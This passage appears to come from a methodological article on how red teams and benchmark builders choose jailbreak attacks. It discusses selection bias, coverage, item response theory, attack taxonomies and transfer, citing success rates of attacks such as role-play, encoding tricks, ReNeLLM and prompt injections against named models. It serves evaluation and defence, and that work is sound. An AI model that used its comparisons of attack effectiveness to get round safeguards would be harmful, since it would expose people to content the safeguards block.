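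The bias is unlikely to be large enough to overturn the result for pairs. The A-MESS pair led the next best pair in the table by 0.209, and the bias shrinks when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this pattern in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* after fixing an error in their original simulation. Testing every set on the same prompts also helps, because an easy batch of prompts raises all the measurements together rather than favouring one set. The lead of 0.078 with four attacks is much less secure.

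Greedy selection and the surrogate chose the same sets at both budgets. This agreement is weaker evidence for those choices if the surrogate learned from the same measurements that greedy selection used, because a lucky measurement could have led both methods to the same set.

Studies of language-model benchmarks suggest how large such effects can be. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated developers who try several equally good versions of a system on 500 test items and report the best score. The reported score was 1.5 points too high for a developer who tried three versions and 4.0 points too high for one who tried 50, and the developer who tried 50 appeared to have the better system 94 percent of the time. A method that searches through many sets has the same advantage over one that proposes a single set.

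Small test sets make the problem worse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that repeatedly generate new candidates and keep those that do best on a fixed set of test items. Scores on those items overstated the improvement after 19 rounds by 10.8 points on average with the smallest test sets, and by 1.8 points with the largest.

A team can avoid most of the bias by splitting its test prompts in two, choosing the set with one half and reporting its utility on the other. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of split to check the top scores on public leaderboards. On average across benchmarks, the leading model's score on the half used to select it differed from its score on the other half by 2.38 points. For cases where a fresh test isn't possible, the paper also developed a statistical correction, which reduced the error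 to 0.73 points.

For attacks, splitting the prompts removes only some of the effect of chance. An in-context defence contains only a few examples, and a set of attacks may do well because those examples happened to be good. A developer who plans to use that exact defence still gets the benefit. Testing whether attacks 1, 2, 3 and 6 are a good choice in general requires building the defence several more times with new examples from the same attacks, and doing the same for the success-rate set.

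Nobody appears to have published such a repeat, or any other replication of the study. A repeat with five new defences for each of the two leading sets of four attacks would take only ten measurements, fewer than greedy selection needs to choose its first two attacks.

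## Choosing attacks for benchmarks and test suites

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that testers run on many models to compare them. Like a red team, its builders have to choose a few attacks from many, but instead of the largest number of broken requests, they may want a high average success rate, clear differences between models, or an example of every known kind of attack. Each goal is a different utility, and the best set for one can be poor for another.

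Suppose a builder has four prompts and room for two. Each prompt applies one attack to one of three harmful requests, and the builder has tried all four on models X, Y and Z.

| Prompt | Request | Kind of attack | Works on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Role-play | X, Y and Z |
| 2 | First | Role-play | X, Y and Z |
| 3 | Second | Role-play | X and Y |
| 4 | Third | Encoding | X |

| Pair | Average success | Requests broken per model | Pairs of models with different scores | Kinds of attack |
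|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 of 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 83% | 1.67 | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 67% | 1.33 | 2 of 3 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 50% | 1.00 | 3 of 3 | 2 |

Prompts 1 and 2 have the highest average success, but 1 and 3 together break the most requests. Prompts 3 and 4 are the only pair that gives all three models different scores. If the builder wants both kinds of attack, 1 and 4 are the pair with the highest average success.

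Ranking attacks by success works when the goal is a high average success rate, because with a fixed number of prompts the average depends only on the sum of their individual success rates. When the goal is to find many distinct failures, overlap matters, because a failure found by several attacks counts only once. Choosing prompts to tell models apart is harder still, because prompts that each separate two models can cancel out. If one prompt works only on model X and another works only on model Y, using both gives the models the same score.

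To represent every kind of attack, the builder can take the most successful prompt of each kind, then fill the remaining places with the most successful prompts left over. No other set of the same size that includes every kind has a higher average success, because replacing any kind's representative with the best prompt of that kind cannot lower the average.

### Selecting prompts by success

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, built benchmarks by generating prompts in bulk and keeping 500. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and ran four published attacks on four small open-weight models, which they call development models. They then used three rules to select prompts:

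- Rank by success: score each prompt by how many development models it works on, and keep the top 500, breaking ties at random.
- Best per goal: go through the requests again and again, each time taking the remaining prompt for that request that does best on the development models.
- Combined selection: take the best prompt for each of the 200 requests, then fill the other 300 places by success.

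The resulting benchmarks were tested on ten other models. Two models count as separated if the 95 percent confidence intervals for their success rates do not overlap.

| Selection rule | Average success (%) | Requests broken by at least one prompt (%) | Requests included (%) | Pairs of models separated, of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1 | 66.7 | 95 | 39 |
| Rank by success | 81.8 | 66.9 | 77.5 | 32 |
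| Best per goal | 73.3 | 85.4 | 100 | 38 |
| Combined selection | 80.3 | 81.0 | 100 | 34 |

Ranking gave the highest average success, as the theory predicts. If $q_p$ is the share of models that prompt $p$ works on, the average success of a set of $n$ prompts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p\in S} q_p,$$

and $q_p$ does not depend on which other prompts are in the set. The result is certain only for the models that supplied the scores. In a second experiment, with attacks that take several turns of conversation, combined selection had a slightly higher average success on the ten new models than ranking did, 78.1 percent against 77.5.

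Ranking did no better than random choice at finding distinct failures, because it left out 45 of the 200 requests. At least one prompt worked on about 86 percent of the requests it included, close to the figure for best per goal. Combined selection avoided most of the loss from omitted requests. Its average success was 1.5 points lower than ranking's, but it broke 14 percent more of the requests.

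The evidence on telling models apart is weaker. Best per goal separated 38 of 45 pairs of models (84.4 percent), and ranking separated 32 (71.1 percent). Zhang and colleagues explain that when most prompts work on most models, the models' scores are close together. But random choice separated 39 pairs, and with multi-turn attacks ranking separated more pairs than best per goal, 32 to 28. None of the three rules selects prompts for how much models disagree on them, so there is no strong reason to expect any of the rules to separate models well.

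### Telling models apart with fewer prompts

A method from educational testing does look for such prompts. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, assume that each model has a single level of safety $\theta$. Each prompt $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply it divides safer models from less safe ones. The probability that a model responds safely is

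$$P_j(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}},$$

and the prompt's Fisher information about that model is $a_j^2P_j(1-P_j)$. The information is highest when the prompt discriminates well and the model is about equally likely to pass or fail.

Spagliardi and colleagues compared two ways of using this number to pick a small test. The first adds up each prompt's information over all the models and keeps the top $k$ prompts. The second greedily adds one prompt at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the total uncertainty about the models' safety levels. The uncertainty about one model is 1 divided by the square root of the information collected about it.

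For example, suppose a test already gives one unit of information about each of two models. Prompts F and G would each add 8 units about the first model and nothing about the second, while H would add 3 units about the second. Ranking picks F and G, which lower the total uncertainty from 2 to 1.24. Greedy selection picks F and H, which lower it to 0.83.

Spagliardi and colleagues used greedy selection and one-by-one ranking to build small tests from six safety benchmarks, then checked how well each test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of ten held-out models. They report results for two test sizes per benchmark, and greedy selection did at least as well as one-by-one ranking in all 12 comparisons. The gap was largest with 51 of the 1,000 prompts in the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, where the Spearman correlation with the full benchmark's ranking was 0.87 for greedy selection, 0.78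 for 51 random prompts, and 0.68 for one-by-one ranking.

Greedy selection did not always outperform random choice either. With 17 prompts from HarmBench, random choice reached 0.92 and greedy selection 0.90. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, random choice did much better once the test had 3,000 questions. The assumption that each model has a single level of safety may also fail. Under that assumption, every prompt favours the safer model, so the cancelling described above cannot occur. But Spagliardi and colleagues note that a model can resist direct requests and still be vulnerable to other attacks.

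Even a well-chosen test may not settle the order of similar models. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models using 12 different wordings of the judge's instructions. The safest and least safe models kept their places, while models in the middle swapped. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found the same pattern when comparing 13 models across benchmarks and scoring methods. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that, among 26 small language models, a model can do well on one safety suite and rank much lower on another. If a benchmark builder picks prompts that separate two similar models, the separation may therefore hold only for one judge and one list of requests.

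### Choosing by kind of attack

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, chooses its jailbreaks by mechanism. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses a taxonomy that sorts single-turn attacks by how they get past a model's safeguards. The taxonomy has four families, eight categories and 17 mechanisms, and each attack belongs only to the mechanism it relies on most. The team implemented 12 published attacks, at least one from every category, and ran them on eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests. The automated judge could not handle one attack, which left one category without results.

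Role-play and template attacks led to unsafe answers 35.7 percent of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8 percent of the time. Encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules and two kinds of small textual change led to unsafe answers between 12.0 and 14.9 percent of the time, not far above the 11.1 percent for requests with no attack.

A builder who ranked attacks by success would have dropped those four weak categories. That would raise the average, but the benchmark would no longer show how a model handles those attacks. Maple and colleagues also suggest that encoding attacks may fail because some models cannot decode the request. If so, a more capable model could be more vulnerable to them, and a benchmark without encoding attacks would not show the change.

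The team still used ranking within the taxonomy to choose each attack's settings. They tried various published settings on about 15 requests and three models, and kept those with the highest success rates. With 15 requests, a single success changes a model's rate by almost 7 percentage points, so some settings may have been chosen by luck. Maple's earlier study with Kumar and Tapwal also found that different settings of an attack succeed on different requests, so the benchmark probably understates what each attack can do. One of the three models was also among the eight in the final test, so Maple and colleagues warn that its measured vulnerability may be too high.

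### When a category is a good substitute for measured overlap

Choosing one attack from each category makes sense if attacks in the same category tend to succeed on the same requests and attacks in different categories tend to succeed on different ones. This approach is most useful before anyone has results for the model in question, when the overlap between attacks can't yet be measured.

Attacks of the same type can behave very differently. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attacks on ten models and sorted the attacks into seven types. Four of the 13 rely on a persuasive or procedural strategy devised by people. Of these four, ReNeLLM, which disguises the request as a harmless task, had the highest mean success rate, at about 67 percent. But it never succeeded on Qwen2.5-Max, where the other three succeeded on 49 to 70 percent of requests. A tester who chose ReNeLLM to represent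 the type because of its high average would have wrongly concluded that Qwen2.5-Max resists attacks of this type.

The opposite mistake is to count two categories as separate when they depend on the same weakness. A suite of the six image attacks described earlier would have looked varied but mostly tested one weakness, that filters could read only text.

Measurements of a model's internal activity suggest that this could be common. Xu and colleagues compared that activity on successful prompts from different attacks. Each attack's prompts formed a separate cluster in an early layer, but in a deep layer the prompts from all the attacks lay in one region, well away from harmless prompts. A defence that recognised that region might stop many kinds of attack at once, although the result does not show that the attacks succeed on the same requests.

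Taxonomies also differ in how they group attacks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven families too, but different ones, and persuasion is its own family. Xu and colleagues put a persuasion attack in the same type as one that hides the request in code. Taking one attack from each group would therefore produce different suites under the two taxonomies.

A team with a table of results can check whether its attack categories predict overlap. For each pair of attacks, it can compare the number of requests that both break with the number expected if their successes were independent. If the excess is no larger within categories than between them, the categories are a poor guide to overlap, and the team should use the measurements to choose attacks instead.

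### Moving a set to another model

In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) found that no single attack on classifiers was best in every setting they tested. They split eight known attacks into components and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new, which they tested on seven datasets covering images, malware and network traffic. The ranking changed with the data, the limits on the attacker and whether the classifier had gone through adversarial training.

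The ranking also changed with the measure. On handwritten digits, two of the known attacks cut accuracy sharply with tiny changes to the image but never brought accuracy below 1 percent. The usual criterion is the size of change needed to get below 1 percent, so both counted as failures and came 136th and 137th out of 192.

Jailbreaks vary at least as much. The table uses Xu and colleagues' results to show how well the three most successful attacks on Llama-3-8B work on other models.

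| Target model | LLM-Adaptive | ActorBreaker | ReNeLLM | Mean of these three | Mean of the target's own top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 68% | 66% | 77% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0% | 73% | 0% | 24% | 68% |
| o1-mini | 0% | 53% | 68.5% | 40.5% | 51.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 35.5% | 79.5% | 40% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 25% | 27% | 17% | 51% |

The attack that did best on Llama-3-8B almost never worked on the other four models. The set of three did better on those models than that attack alone, because it includes the strongest attack on three of the four. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the set misses the three best attacks, one of which succeeded 64 percent of the time. All of these models are now old, but there is no reason to expect attack rankings to vary less among newer ones.

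In that table, the attackers prepared fresh prompts for each model, but a benchmark reuses finished prompts, which tests transfer differently. Xu and colleagues also wrote prompts on four models and tried them on three others. GPTFuzzer, which mutates existing templates, succeeded 52 percent of the time when it could work on its target directly, the fifth-highest rate, but its transferred prompts succeeded only 8 percent of the time. PAP, a persuasion attack, kept most of its success rate. A benchmark builder who needs prompts that transfer should therefore score them on models that weren't used to create them.

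Jailbreak Distillation does something close to this by keeping prompts that work on several development models. Its top-ranked prompts succeeded more often on 10 of 13 new models than they did on average on the development models. Zhang and colleagues write that the prompts succeeded more than 60 percent of the time on every new model, but one of their tables gives 7 percent for a version of Llama-3-8B that its developers had hardened against jailbreaks. The prompts transferred well between models with ordinary safety training, reaching 94 percent on Llama-3.1-70B, but hardly at all to the hardened model, which has a different kind of defence.

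Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They found that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer if it is strong on the first model and if the two models represent text in similar ways. This is a reason to choose development models that resemble the ones the benchmark will test.

The strength of the development model also matters. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) studied prompt injections, instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads. Attacks that worked on GPT-5, the most robust model tested, also worked on the other models 82.5 percent of the time on average, while many attacks found on weaker models failed on GPT-5. Selecting attacks on the strongest available model therefore gives prompts that work on many models. This is a drawback when the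 goal is to compare models, because a prompt that works on all of them doesn't reveal any difference between them.

### What to report from a table of results

A team can calculate several useful numbers from its record of which attack broke which request. The simplest is union success, the share of requests broken by at least one attack. The team should report it beside the success rate of the best single attack. The difference is the share of requests that the best attack failed to break but another attack broke.

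The second is, for each attack, the number of requests that only that attack breaks. This is the attack's leave-one-out value for union success, counted in requests. The counts show which attacks the others can't fully replace, but two attacks with a count of zero may be duplicates of each other, so the team may still need one of them.

The third is a curve that shows how many requests are broken as the team adds attacks. Plotting it for more than one order makes the loss from ranking visible, as in the running example:

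| Number of attacks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added greedily | 8 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Added by success rate | 8 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Average over all sets of that size | 5 | 8.67 | 11 | 12 |

If the first two rows are nearly the same, ranking was good enough for this collection. If the greedy curve flattens early, a few attacks achieve most of what the full collection does, and the next tester can start with those. Attacks outside the collection could still add more, even if the curve is flat.

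When attacks differ greatly in how many tokens they use, the horizontal axis should show tokens rather than the number of attacks. On Llama-3-8B, Xu and colleagues found that LLM-Adaptive succeeded on 97 percent of requests and used about 444,000 tokens per attack, while CodeAttacker succeeded on 57.5 percent and used about 900. A curve that counts each as one attack would hide this roughly 500-fold difference in token use.

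Two checks make these numbers more trustworthy. The team can choose the greedy order on half the requests and draw the curve on the other half. It can also run the best attack several times and report the union of those runs, which shows how much of the full union could come from repeated tries alone. The second check needs new queries, but only for that attack.

Judge errors are a bigger problem for a union than for an average, because one false alarm is enough to mark a request as broken. If a judge wrongly flags 5 percent of safe answers, independently each time, a request that none of 11 attacks really breaks has a 43 percent chance of counting as broken. Real judges can have higher error rates. The MLCommons judge flagged 37.9 percent of the safe answers in a human-labelled set as unsafe, although its error rate must have been lower in the benchmark, where it flagged only 18.65 percent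 of all answers to attacks. If people can check only a few answers by hand, they should start with the requests that only one attack broke, because a single judge error could explain each of those results.
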